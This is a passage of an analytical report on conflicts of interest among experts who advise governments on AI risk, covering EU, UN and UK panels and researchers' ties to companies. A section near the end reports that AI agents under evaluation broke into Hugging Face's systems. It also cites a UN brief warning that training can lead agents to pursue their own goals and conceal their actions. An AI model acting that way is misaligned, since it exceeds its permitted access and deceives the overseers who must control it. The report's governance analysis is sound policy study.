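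### Reputation, past work and advocacy

Researchers know much less about non-financial interests. Nejstgaard and colleagues found only one eligible study, which covered 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Guidelines with a radiologist as an author were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening, but the confidence interval for that ratio ran from 0.92 to 4.77. Radiologists also earn money from screening, so even this study doesn't isolate the effect of a non-financial interest.

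An earlier version of Cooper and Riskind's study of FDA committees, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, found that members' expertise and links to advocacy groups predicted their votes for or against approval better than financial ties did. This suggests that members' outlooks matter, but not that advocacy groups caused those outlooks, since people usually join such groups because they already have strong views.

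Experts disagree about whether to call these interests conflicts. In a 2016 essay, Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy argued against it because everyone has beliefs, a professional background and personal experiences, and nobody can give these up the way they could give up a consultancy. They thought that treating them as conflicts would distract from financial ties and could exclude people whose experience a committee needs. Bero also co-wrote the 2020 review, which calls the term debatable.

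*How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* quotes a wider definition by Akl and colleagues (2022), which includes any past, current or expected interest that creates a significant risk of inappropriate influence. It covers intellectual and personal interests as well as benefits to a person's professional status. The argument for it is that a scientist whose career is built on a theory may find it harder to vote against the theory than against a company that once paid for a lecture. *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, an earlier National Academies report for the FDA, kept the Academies' usual distinction between conflict and bias, and called a member's firm convictions "intellectual bias".

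The wider definition describes real pressures, but it is hard to apply evenly. A researcher complained in the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025) that the FDA had replaced most committee meetings with ad hoc panels that had apparent "intellectual conflicts of interest" on the administration's favourite topics. Kennedy had made a similar complaint about the vaccine advisers he dismissed.

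An advisory body can avoid much of this by restricting recusal to specific non-financial interests that outsiders can check. For example, a member who wrote a disputed study has a personal stake in how the committee judges it, and can leave that judgment to others while taking part in the rest of the work.

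## Ties between AI experts and AI companies

Drug regulators can usually find specialists with no stake in the drug under review. An AI panel has fewer such specialists to choose from, because most new AI PhDs take jobs in industry and about a third of recent AI papers have an author at a company. Ties are probably even more common among the senior researchers a panel would invite first. Some of these ties take forms that older conflict rules don't cover, such as free access to models or a promise not to criticize a former employer.

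### How common the ties are

In 2024, 65 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who entered industry, academia or government chose industry, down from 77 percent in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The share fell because the number taking academic jobs rose from 79 to 145, while the number joining companies hardly changed, from 280 to 288. These figures cover only first jobs, so they miss professors who later moved to a company or took a second post at one.

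Joint papers show how far the ties extend into universities. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) used a language model to classify author affiliations on AI preprints (papers posted before peer review). Of the 28,370 preprints from 2025 that the model could classify, 35 percent had at least one industry author, down from 38 percent in 2021. It could not classify another 16,462. Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 of those by hand and found an industry author on 38 percent, so leaving them out probably doesn't distort the result much.

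The share of papers with industry authors has grown in research on language processing, the field behind chatbots. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) found industry authors on 28 percent of 58,687 papers over the whole period and on more than a third in 2024. Company staff wrote fewer than 3 percent of all the papers on their own, so most papers with industry authors were collaborations with other institutions. Bosten and Kleinberg count every industry affiliation as a conflict of interest, a broader definition than advisory bodies use.

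Other counts differ because they cover different subfields and define industry involvement differently. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports industry collaboration on 11 percent of machine learning papers from 2020 to 2024, and on 40 to 60 percent of web search and information retrieval papers over a longer period. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) found that the share of papers with an industry author at five leading AI conferences has fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. They suggest that companies may have become more reluctant to publish work close to their products. If so, the decline is a poor measure of how many researchers have ties to companies.

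Companies may do a larger share of AI safety research than of AI research in general. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers published by a selection of leading companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies produced 255 of the 693 papers on safety and reliability (37 percent), compared with 29 percent of all generative AI papers. The selection doesn't represent the whole field, but it includes many of the institutions where a panel on AI risk would look for members.

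### Company money in universities

The best-known early count of company funding is by Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*. They looked up 267 tenure-track computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and recorded whether any of 14 technology companies had ever given them a grant or award, paid for their graduate education or employed them, including as interns or consultants. They relied on information the professors had published about themselves, and marked a professor as unknown if there was too little of it.

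| | All professors (267) | Working on AI (135) | Published on AI ethics (49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company grant or award, of those with known funding** | 52% | 58% | 58% |
| **Any financial tie, of those with a known history** | 84% | 88% | 97% |
| **Any financial tie, if every unknown had none** | 47% | 56% | 65% |

The 97 percent is 32 of the 33 people whose ties could be determined, and another 16 were unknown. Even if none of the unknown professors had a tie, as the last row assumes, almost two thirds of the professors who had written about AI ethics did. But the count includes a student internship from decades earlier, which few advisory bodies would treat as a conflict. All four universities are among the richest and most prominent in the field, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn that the results don't apply to academics in general.

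*The Elephant in the Room* (2023), a later study of authors at a leading language-processing conference in 2022, reports similar results for a wider group. Sixty-six percent of the faculty authors with information online had received industry funding. The share was 72 percent in the United States, 69 percent in China and 38 percent in Europe.

This difference matters for a dispute about the EU's scientific panel on AI. ICCL, which wants the panel free of all conflicts of interest, told the European Commission that excellent members would not be difficult to recruit, because the EU and its member states fund the best academics. The European figure partly supports this claim, but publicly funded professors can also take company money. Younger European researchers also have more ties, since 65 percent of the European student authors had received industry funding or interned at a company. Among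 US students, 81 percent had some financial relationship with industry.

The share of papers that count as industry-funded is much lower than the share of people who do. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 percent of papers at ten leading AI conferences acknowledged industry funding in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022. A professor who has had one Google grant in ten years counts as funded in a survey of people, but most of that professor's papers don't count as funded. Counts based on acknowledgements also miss funding that authors don't mention.

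A study of a neighbouring field suggests that the most prominent researchers have the most ties. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers on social media in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. They searched for authors who had recently been funded by, collaborated with or worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Of the 1,210 authors, 21 percent had such a tie, but 49 percent of the papers had at least one author who did. Almost all authors with six or more of these papers had a tie.

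Readers could identify fewer than half of the tied papers from the papers themselves. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a tie that the journals' rules covered. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also compared academic editors' CVs with public records and found that the records showed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. If AI research is similar, the counts above are too low, and a panel that checks declarations against published papers will miss many grants.

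### Salaries, shares and exit agreements

The most direct tie is a job at a frontier lab, which often comes with shares. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion in shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Someone who still holds such shares may have most of their wealth in one company, and a panel's advice on regulation could change that company's value.

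Employers can also influence what their scientists publish. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told researchers to "strike a positive tone". Some people work for both a company and a university. For example, Toronto's Vector Institute gets about a third of its money from industry, and its faculty has included a Google vice president and the heads of AI at other companies. A panel that records only one affiliation for each member could count such people as academics.

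People who work on AI safety disagree about whether lab staff who assess risks should hold shares. Critics argue that these staff shouldn't stand to lose large sums if they conclude that a model is too dangerous to release. Others reply that without shares, safety jobs would pay much less than jobs making models more capable, and labs would lose strong researchers who care about both safety and money. Safety staff's shares lose value in the same way as anyone else's, so a panel has to decide whether these staff count as insiders, even if it doesn't settle whether they should hold shares.

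Former staff of AI companies may keep their shares for years, and some have promised not to criticize the company they left. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After Vox reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former staff from them. A panel member bound by such an agreement might be sued for signing a report that criticizes the company.

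Ordinary confidentiality rules can also keep experts from telling a panel what they know. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, limits information about an unreleased model to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by a codename. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) also tells staff not to comment on labs based on non-public information. These precautions are sensible because labs would otherwise share less. But a METR researcher on a panel might know that the panel's draft was wrong about a model and be unable to explain why.

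### Grants, credits and access to models

Companies support university research with money, computing time and early access to their models. Amazon co-sponsored a $20 million research programme on fairness in AI with the US National Science Foundation. Abdalla and Abdalla cite this as an example of companies funding work on the ethics of their own products. Under the National Academies' current rules, a grant from the programme would probably not count as a conflict of interest if the foundation awarded it on merit and Amazon could not restrict publication.

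Computing credits and model access are harder to classify because no money reaches the researcher, but they can be more important than a grant. A researcher who loses a grant can apply to another funder, but only Google can provide access to an unreleased Google model. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that it is nearly impossible to study companies' systems critically without the companies' permission, so academics who want to do useful work have to expose themselves to conflicts of interest.

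*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that most scientists know they should report payments and shares, but differ on whether to declare past funding, special access to data or collaboration with a company.

### Evaluators who depend on the labs

Outside groups that test frontier models are obvious candidates for an AI panel because they understand the most capable systems and don't work for the companies that build them. But they can't do much of their work without those companies.

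METR has taken no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier labs, or donations made at their direction. However, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and large numbers of free tokens, the units companies use to measure and charge for model use. METR relies on foundations and individual donors, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the EU's AI Office. In August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months.

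For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence. The companies had no editorial control over the report, but they decided which non-public evidence METR could publish. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they can't see. METR also needs the same companies' cooperation for its next report.

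Another evaluation group, Apollo Research, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in larger, established industries, as part of building a healthy market for evaluations. Payment creates an obvious financial tie, but refusing it doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. A lab can withdraw free tokens at any time, whereas a paid contract could guarantee access until the work is finished, which might give the evaluator more freedom to publish unfavorable results.

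The EU is trying to measure this kind of independence. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that could pose systemic risks to evaluate them, and the accompanying code of practice provides for outside evaluators. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, presented proposed requirements for these evaluators to experts from 19 organisations. The office plans to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October with a report on the workshop.

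The AI Office wants evaluators to be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Operational influence could include dependence on the developer for access, which a purely financial test would miss. A score can also distinguish a discount on tokens from a contract that supplies half an evaluator's income. The participants asked the Office to clarify its criteria for financial and management independence, and the Office has said its views may change. It chose the participating organisations partly for their experience in evaluating models, so some of them were probably commenting on a system that would later score them.

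The proposal doesn't determine who can sit on an official panel. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) excluded the independence requirements for the EU's scientific panel from the workshop.

### Donors, founders and public positions

An expert's funding can also depend on a lab's success if it comes from a donor who has invested in the lab. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and donors advised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder has been the investor Jaan Tallinn. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Schmidt as a participant. The announcement doesn't show what either of them owns now, or that either has tried to influence METR. But a rule against donations from lab employees doesn't exclude people who have invested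 in labs, and a researcher may not know what a foundation's donors own.

Founders often have the largest stake. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Investors valued the company at $32 billion the next year, although it had not released a product. A company that presents itself as the safe alternative could gain if a panel concluded that its competitors were careless. In the 2016 biotechnology dispute, the National Academies reasoned that technologies not yet in use create no conflict. That reasoning would allow the founder of a company like Safe Superintelligence to advise on rules for its industry.

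Some experts have built their careers on a public position about AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread. Any of the four might be embarrassed to sign a report that supported the other side. Advisory bodies usually treat this kind of commitment as bias and balance it with other views. That is reasonable here because these experts' views are public.

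### Which way a tie pushes

A yes vote on a drug helps its maker, but it is much less clear which conclusion about AI risk would help a frontier lab.

A lab employee may gain from playing risks down, because a reassuring report makes expensive rules and delays less likely. The same employee may also gain from stressing risks, because a warning that AI could soon become dangerous suggests that the lab's products are extremely powerful, which may attract investors. Strict rules can also protect a large lab from smaller competitors that can't afford to comply, and they may suit a company that uses safety as a selling point.

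Independent safety researchers have incentives too, because much of their funding comes from donors who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and who could lose interest if the danger were found to be small. METR's $71 million is for work such as risk assessments and investigations of AI incidents. Donors may simply be paying for work that needs doing, so this doesn't mean METR exaggerates. But a panel can't treat safety researchers as a neutral standard for measuring the bias of lab employees.

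An AI panel cannot correct for industry ties by assuming that everyone with such ties understates the risk. Two members with ties to different labs may want opposite conclusions, and one member may have reasons to lean both ways. For example, a donor who owns shares in a lab and funds research into its dangers could lose money if the research led to strict regulation.

Industry ties may more predictably affect which questions researchers ask. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms. They could not show that company money caused this. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* reports that AI companies' safety papers concentrate on testing models and on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) and pay little attention to risks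 after deployment. A panel of people from these companies might judge the evidence fairly but have little to say about harms that their employers rarely study.

### Eight candidates under three tests

The table applies the National Academies' current test, the IPCC's policy and US federal conflict law to eight typical candidates for a hypothetical panel. The panel is advising on a rule that would require outside testing before any frontier lab released a new model. The results are readings of the written rules, not decisions by the three bodies. "Not covered" means that the test doesn't address the tie, so the candidate could serve despite it.

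| Candidate | National Academies | IPCC | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lab employee with unsold shares** | Excluded | Excluded unless resolved | Excluded without a waiver |
| **Former employee who kept shares** | Excluded | Excluded unless resolved | Excluded without a waiver |
| **Former employee without shares who promised not to criticize the lab** | Admitted with declaration | Not covered | Not covered after a year |
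| **Professor with an unrestricted grant and computing credits from a lab** | Admitted with declaration | Admitted with declaration | Admitted with declaration |
| **Evaluator who gets free model access but no pay from labs** | Not covered | Admitted with declaration | Not covered |
| **Founder of a safety-oriented AI start-up** | Excluded if the effect on the company is predictable | Excluded unless resolved | Excluded without a waiver |
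| **Researcher whose foundation grant comes from a lab investor** | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| **Author known for a strong position on AI risk** | Admitted with declaration | Admitted as a source of bias | Not covered |

The first two rows assume that the shares are worth more than the Academies' limit of $15,000. In both rows, the shares determine the result under federal law. A lab employee who owned no shares could probably take part, because of the exemption for an employer's interest in rules that affect a whole industry. The Academies would still exclude that employee if the panel's advice could directly and predictably affect the lab's finances. The IPCC's results are the least certain, since it decides case by case and has let an ExxonMobil scientist be a lead author.

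The Academies' conflict-of-interest tests could also exclude staff of a group that sells AI evaluations, because the group would gain customers if labs had to buy outside evaluations. That financial interest is real, but the usual worry about evaluators is that they depend on the labs' goodwill, and a rule that guaranteed them access would reduce that dependence.

Several common AI ties fall outside the tests entirely or get little attention:

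- free access to models, when the lab can withdraw it at any time
- a promise not to criticize a former employer, which can outlast both the job and the shares
- a donor's investments in a lab
- a professor's need to place students in internships and jobs at the labs.

The older tests are based on an expert's property and the payments they receive. These were a fair guide to drug company ties, but relying on them can produce odd results in AI. For example, the Academies would exclude someone with $16,000 of shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, if the panel's advice could directly and predictably affect the shares' value. They would probably admit a professor whose whole laboratory runs on Google's computing credits, provided the professor declared this.

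## The rules of the official AI panels

Three official bodies now assess AI for governments, and each treats ties to AI companies differently. The European Union bars its experts from working for AI companies and publishes their declarations of interests. The United Nations requires its experts to disclose conflicts of interest but lets employees of AI companies serve. The International AI Safety Report, which the UK government commissioned, relies mostly on including a wide range of contributors and reporting their disagreements. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has had a role in all three.

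### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's panel helps the AI Office enforce the AI Act. Its 60 experts advise on which general-purpose models pose systemic risks and how to evaluate them. They can also send the office a "qualified alert" about a particular model if a majority of the panel agrees, so their decisions can directly affect a company. The Commission took applications from June to September 2025 and announced the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

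Under *Article 68* of the Act, experts may not take instructions from anyone, and each must publicly declare their interests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires experts to be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, where the relationship could affect their independence. Candidates had to meet this test when they applied, and members must meet it throughout their two-year terms.

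This is easier to apply than the National Academies' test, because nobody has to predict how the panel's advice would affect a company's finances. But "provider" covers far more than frontier labs. Under the Act, a public body that puts an AI system into service under its own name can be a provider, even if it charges nothing. A strict ban on contracts with providers could therefore exclude professors whose university had released a model. The Commission can ignore such cases because the rule covers only relationships that could affect independence, but it then has to decide which contracts are harmless.

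A person can have any of several ties common in AI and still pass the test. A company that funds a professor's laboratory usually contracts with the university, not the professor. Staff of evaluation groups can also pass, because any agreement with an AI lab is between the lab and their employer. One member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded the evaluation group Apollo Research. The test covers only current ties, so former lab employees can join. Two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. The test also doesn't cover shares, although the Commission could reject a large shareholder under the regulation's general impartiality requirement.

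The declaration is meant to reveal conflicts of interest that the employment test misses. Experts must list any interest that might compromise their independence or reasonably appear to, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and must update the declaration whenever something changes. The European Commission publishes the declarations with the members' biographies, and the regulation also requires it to publish their CVs. Outsiders can therefore compare an expert's declaration with the CV, as staff at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) do.

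#### Assigning work and removing members

The panel's secretariat, run jointly by the AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre, must identify and manage conflicts. It doesn't have to rely on recusal, because most tasks need only a few people. After consulting the chair, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur and two contributors for each task, taking possible conflicts into account. An expert whose employer depends on one lab for access to models could work on another lab's models instead, much as EMA moves experts between drugs.

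This helps less with qualified alerts, because members can prepare them on their own initiative and the whole panel votes on them. An expert who would never be assigned to a task about a particular lab could still vote on an alert about that lab, unless the panel's rules of procedure prevent it.

The AI Office can dismiss an expert who fails the independence test or doesn't declare an interest. The Commission also keeps a reserve list of qualified candidates it did not appoint, so it can replace a member without a new search. This makes the rules easier to enforce, since a common reason for tolerating a conflict is that nobody else is available.

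The office has a stake in these decisions, though. It receives the panel's advice, and an alert about a danger it had overlooked could embarrass it. The regulation gives members some protection by tying dismissal to the conditions of membership, whereas the US health secretary could dismiss a whole vaccine committee without finding fault with any member. But the Commission could still drop an awkward expert by not renewing their two-year term.

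#### Nationality and opinion

The regulation is much more precise about nationality than about opinion. The Commission must appoint between one and three people from each EU country and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if suitable people apply. Nationals of these countries must fill at least four fifths of the seats. In the published list, they fill 49 of the 60 seats, one more than the minimum, and all 27 EU countries have a member. Only two members are American and one is Chinese, although the leading labs are mostly in those two countries.

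Members must cover a range of disciplines, and the Commission prefers the candidate of the underrepresented gender when two are equally qualified. The regulation doesn't require a range of views on how dangerous AI is or limit how many members can come from the same institution. The University of Cambridge reports that three members work at its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and that two more used to. The members have nominated one of the three, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, as chair. Five people out of 60 can't control a vote, but they may share assumptions, and national quotas don't prevent that.

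#### The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' proposal

In 2024, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked the Commission for a panel without any conflicts of interest. As a fallback, it suggested that experts with industry ties could contribute through the AI Act's separate advisory forum, where companies, civil society groups and academics give the Commission their views.

The Commission's employment test meets much of this demand. It keeps lab employees and consultants off the panel, but it doesn't automatically exclude people with university grants, shares or free access to models. Placing those people in the forum too would have an advantage, because everyone there openly presents an interest or a point of view. The drawback would be greatest in the work that most needs inside knowledge. Panel members can ask the AI Office to demand information from a developer, and those working on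 the task can see the reply. Experts who understand a lab's systems from testing them would be more useful in that role than in a forum.

### The UN's panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and publishes an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, excluding military uses. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires candidates to provide "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest", which may be financial, professional or personal, when nominated and to continue doing so if appointed. Earlier drafts only encouraged disclosure.

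The requirement is broad, but the resolution attaches almost no consequences to what candidates disclose. It rules out only one tie, a job in the UN system. It doesn't appoint anyone to review the disclosures, provide for recusal or set a penalty for leaving something out. It also requires candidates to disclose only conflicts of interest, not all relevant ties. Candidates therefore have to decide for themselves which ties amount to a conflict, a judgment that most other bodies leave to staff or a committee.

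The gaps resulted partly from a political compromise. Before the panel existed, Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations. According to Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution instead. Developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel, but richer countries strongly opposed this. There was wide agreement that the panel should be independent of big technology companies, but the resolution doesn't explain how to ensure this.

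At the IPCC and the biodiversity panel IPBES, member governments jointly decide the conflict-of-interest policy. The AI panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must write and apply its rules themselves. This protects the panel from governments, but it means the people with the most power over a report also design the checks on their own interests.

#### Members from technology companies

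In June 2026, Oweke counted four members whose main jobs were at big US technology companies. He doesn't name them, but the UN's *Panel Members* lists Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. The EU's employment test would probably exclude all four.

The UN's biographies show other commercial ties. Román Orús co-founded the technology company Multiverse Computing and is one of its executives, Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, and Tuka Alhanai, Vukosi Marivate and Piotr Sankowski helped to found technology firms. The count of four covers only people employed by one kind of company, and more members than that have some tie to the AI industry.

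The resolution's balance rules do little to limit these ties. No more than two members may have the same nationality or affiliation. But the four employees of US companies are from Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy, so none of them counts toward the limit of two Americans. The limit on affiliations would stop Google from having three employees on the panel, but it would allow 20 companies to have two each.

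The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended allowing no more than three experts with industry ties in each working group and giving companies a separate advisory council. That would have kept some inside knowledge in the working groups without letting those experts dominate them. The resolution has no such limit. Company employees hold four of the 40 seats, too few to outvote the others, but one of them could have considerable influence over a chapter if few colleagues know the subject.

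Ties to governments have also caused disagreement. When the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The panel's only Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Members serve in a personal capacity, but that doesn't show how free they are to contradict their own governments.

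#### What the UN does with the disclosures

The UN's *FAQ* explains its safeguards briefly. It says that members must disclose their interests and serve in a personal capacity, and that this "helps to ensure" impartial advice. It doesn't mention recusal.

Peter Kahl, who writes a newsletter on governance, gives a more reassuring account in *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026). He says the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and, where necessary, agreed on measures to deal with conflicts, including recusal. Kahl presents this as a good example for other institutions. This process goes well beyond what the resolution requires, but the public can't judge how well it works without knowing which members agreed to recuse themselves and from what.

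In July 2026, two days after the panel's first report reached governments in Geneva, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). One of their complaints was that the report contained no declarations of members' interests. The report named the panel's funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not state what they had given or on what conditions.

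Tucker and colleagues asked the panel to publish full declarations for every member. They also wanted a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal, because declarations achieve little if nobody acts on them. They proposed pooling contributions to protect the panel from its donors, so that no government would pay for a specific piece of work. They said their criticisms were not evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

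The resolution invites contributions from governments, foundations and the private sector, and requires that the panel's donors be made public. It does not bar the panel from taking money from AI companies. Funding is a practical question because the General Assembly told the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to support the panel from existing resources. When he was asked how an organisation short of cash would do that, he said there would be many possibilities for finding funding, according to a UN transcript.

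Two of the Umeå group's objections would apply even if no member had ties. The report warns that AI developers do many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. The researchers also thought that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrored the work of some of the panel's most prominent members. The report presents a broad consensus, with a note that "no member endorses every point". Readers would learn more about the panel's balance if the report showed which points members disputed and why.

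The article discloses that the critics also had some connections. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the article's publisher has received money from the Omidyar Network.

The UN has been clearer about the panel's independence from the UN itself. Tucker and colleagues wanted a firewall between the panel and its secretariat, which the UN's digital technology office coordinates. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work and that the findings need no UN approval.

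### The brief on the OpenAI incident

The panel's first thematic brief tested these arrangements because it concerned a specific company. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the UN's announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. Oweke notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, so if a member with a stake in the subject influences a draft, this is less likely to be corrected.

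Several members worked for companies with a stake in the findings. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, while Google and Meta compete with it. The UN's announcement doesn't mention any declarations of interest or recusals for the brief and describes the panel as 40 independent experts.

Recusal would have been practical for the part about OpenAI's conduct, because the panel had plenty of other members and the subject was narrow enough to identify who had an interest in it. In the case about a drug for alcohol dependence, the EU's highest court wanted experts with a stake in a rival product kept out of the discussion as well as the vote. The UN panel isn't bound by that ruling, but the same reasoning would exclude employees of OpenAI's investors and competitors from judging OpenAI. This reasoning is harder to apply to the panel's wider conclusion about training methods, because that conclusion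 affects every company that builds such agents.

Four days after the brief came out on 21 September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. According to the news site's headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response.

Ties through a donor are weaker than a salary or shares. But if the UN accepts that there are conflicts, it has more reason to publish members' declarations. Readers could then judge how close the ties are and whether the panel acted on them before assessing the company concerned. The resolution requires members to disclose their conflicts only to the UN, which doesn't have to share them.

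### The International AI Safety Report

The UK government commissioned Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report after the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a representative to its advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. By contrast, governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line.

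The chair has much more power here than on the other two panels. According to Kahl, Bengio had authority over the report's scope and chose its writers and senior advisers. The chair's interests therefore matter more than those of any one contributor.

The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) summarises the report's written principles and procedures. They include commitments to openness, transparency, diverse expertise and evaluation based on evidence. Contributors should work towards a consensus and explain where and why experts disagree, and they can have dissenting views noted in the report. These are sensible rules for handling bias, and they address a criticism that Tucker and colleagues later made of the UN panel. But the summary doesn't mention declarations of interests, recusal or any tie that would keep someone from contributing.

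A contract for the report's staff raised a question about conflicts of interest in 2025. That April, the government gave notice that it would award £720,000 without competition to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. Kahl recounts that the government justified this partly by Mila's "unique relationship" with Bengio, the report's chair. The report needed researchers and writers who answered to him, and Mila could employ them.

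British procurement law required an assessment of conflicts before a contract was awarded, and officials prepared one. When a member of the House of Lords asked the government to publish it, or at least a summary, a minister replied that the law only required confirmation that the assessment had taken place. Kahl notes that the minister did not say whether the government would publish a summary.

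The reply is correct about the legal minimum but doesn't address the reason for asking. Hiring the chair's own institute may well have been the best way to support the chair. Outsiders still can't tell whether officials considered Bengio's relationship with Mila a possible conflict or only a reason to award the contract. The government was more open about Matt Clifford's role at the research agency ARIA. In that case, McDonald set out the terms of the recusal in a letter to Parliament.

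### One expert on several panels

The UN and EU panels have 100 seats between them, held by 99 people. Bengio is the only person on both, and he co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Kahl lists further roles for him, including chairing the group that advises Canada's AI safety institute. His last documented term as chair of the International AI Safety Report ran until 31 March 2026, four weeks after the UN panel elected its co-chairs.

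Kahl's main example of how such roles can interact is the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million run by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body. When the government launched the fund in July 2025, it named Bengio as one of its expert advisers. The fund later supported a project he leads at LawZero, a non-profit he founded.

In October 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what part the advisers had played in funding decisions, what interests they had declared, who had to recuse themselves and how much LawZero had received. The government answered that LawZero had been awarded up to £697,756 over 21 months. The grant covered the organisation's staff costs and overheads and was not a payment to Bengio. The government also said the advisers had "no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". According to Kahl, it did not answer the question about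 declarations and recusals.

The AI Security Institute's description of the process is consistent with the government's answer on selection. The institute received more than 800 applications, invited 101 full proposals, and had expert reviewers and a moderation board assess them before it chose 60 projects. The institute does not mention the advisory board in this description.

That largely answers the worry that advisers picked their own projects. It is still unclear whether they helped to design the programme before applying to it. Influencing a fund's priorities gives an applicant an advantage even if other people judge the applications. The government announced the advisory board on the day it published the first call for proposals, so the advisers could have influenced the call only if the government had consulted them beforehand. Kahl found no answer on whether it did, and describes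 this as a question for the institution, not an allegation against Bengio.

The grant also creates an indirect tie to AI companies. The AI Security Institute lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the project's backers, alongside governments and foundations. Bengio's organisation therefore receives money from a fund that OpenAI supports, while Bengio co-chairs the panel that assessed OpenAI's conduct. This is probably not a serious financial conflict, because the money comes through a government programme with many backers and the panel's brief is unfavourable to OpenAI.

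A stronger concern is that LawZero has a technical alternative to promote. It is using its grant to work on "Scientist AI", a system it describes as safe by design. In the UN's announcement of the brief, Bengio said the incident "raises serious questions about the way AI agents are currently trained". A finding that current methods are dangerous supports the case for Bengio's alternative and perhaps for funding it. Most advisory bodies would treat this as a view to balance against others, much as the IPCC let a Greenpeace employee help write the chapter that assessed Greenpeace's energy scenario. It is a reason to have someone with a different view lead the drafting of such a brief, or at least review it, but it isn't evidence that the finding is wrong.

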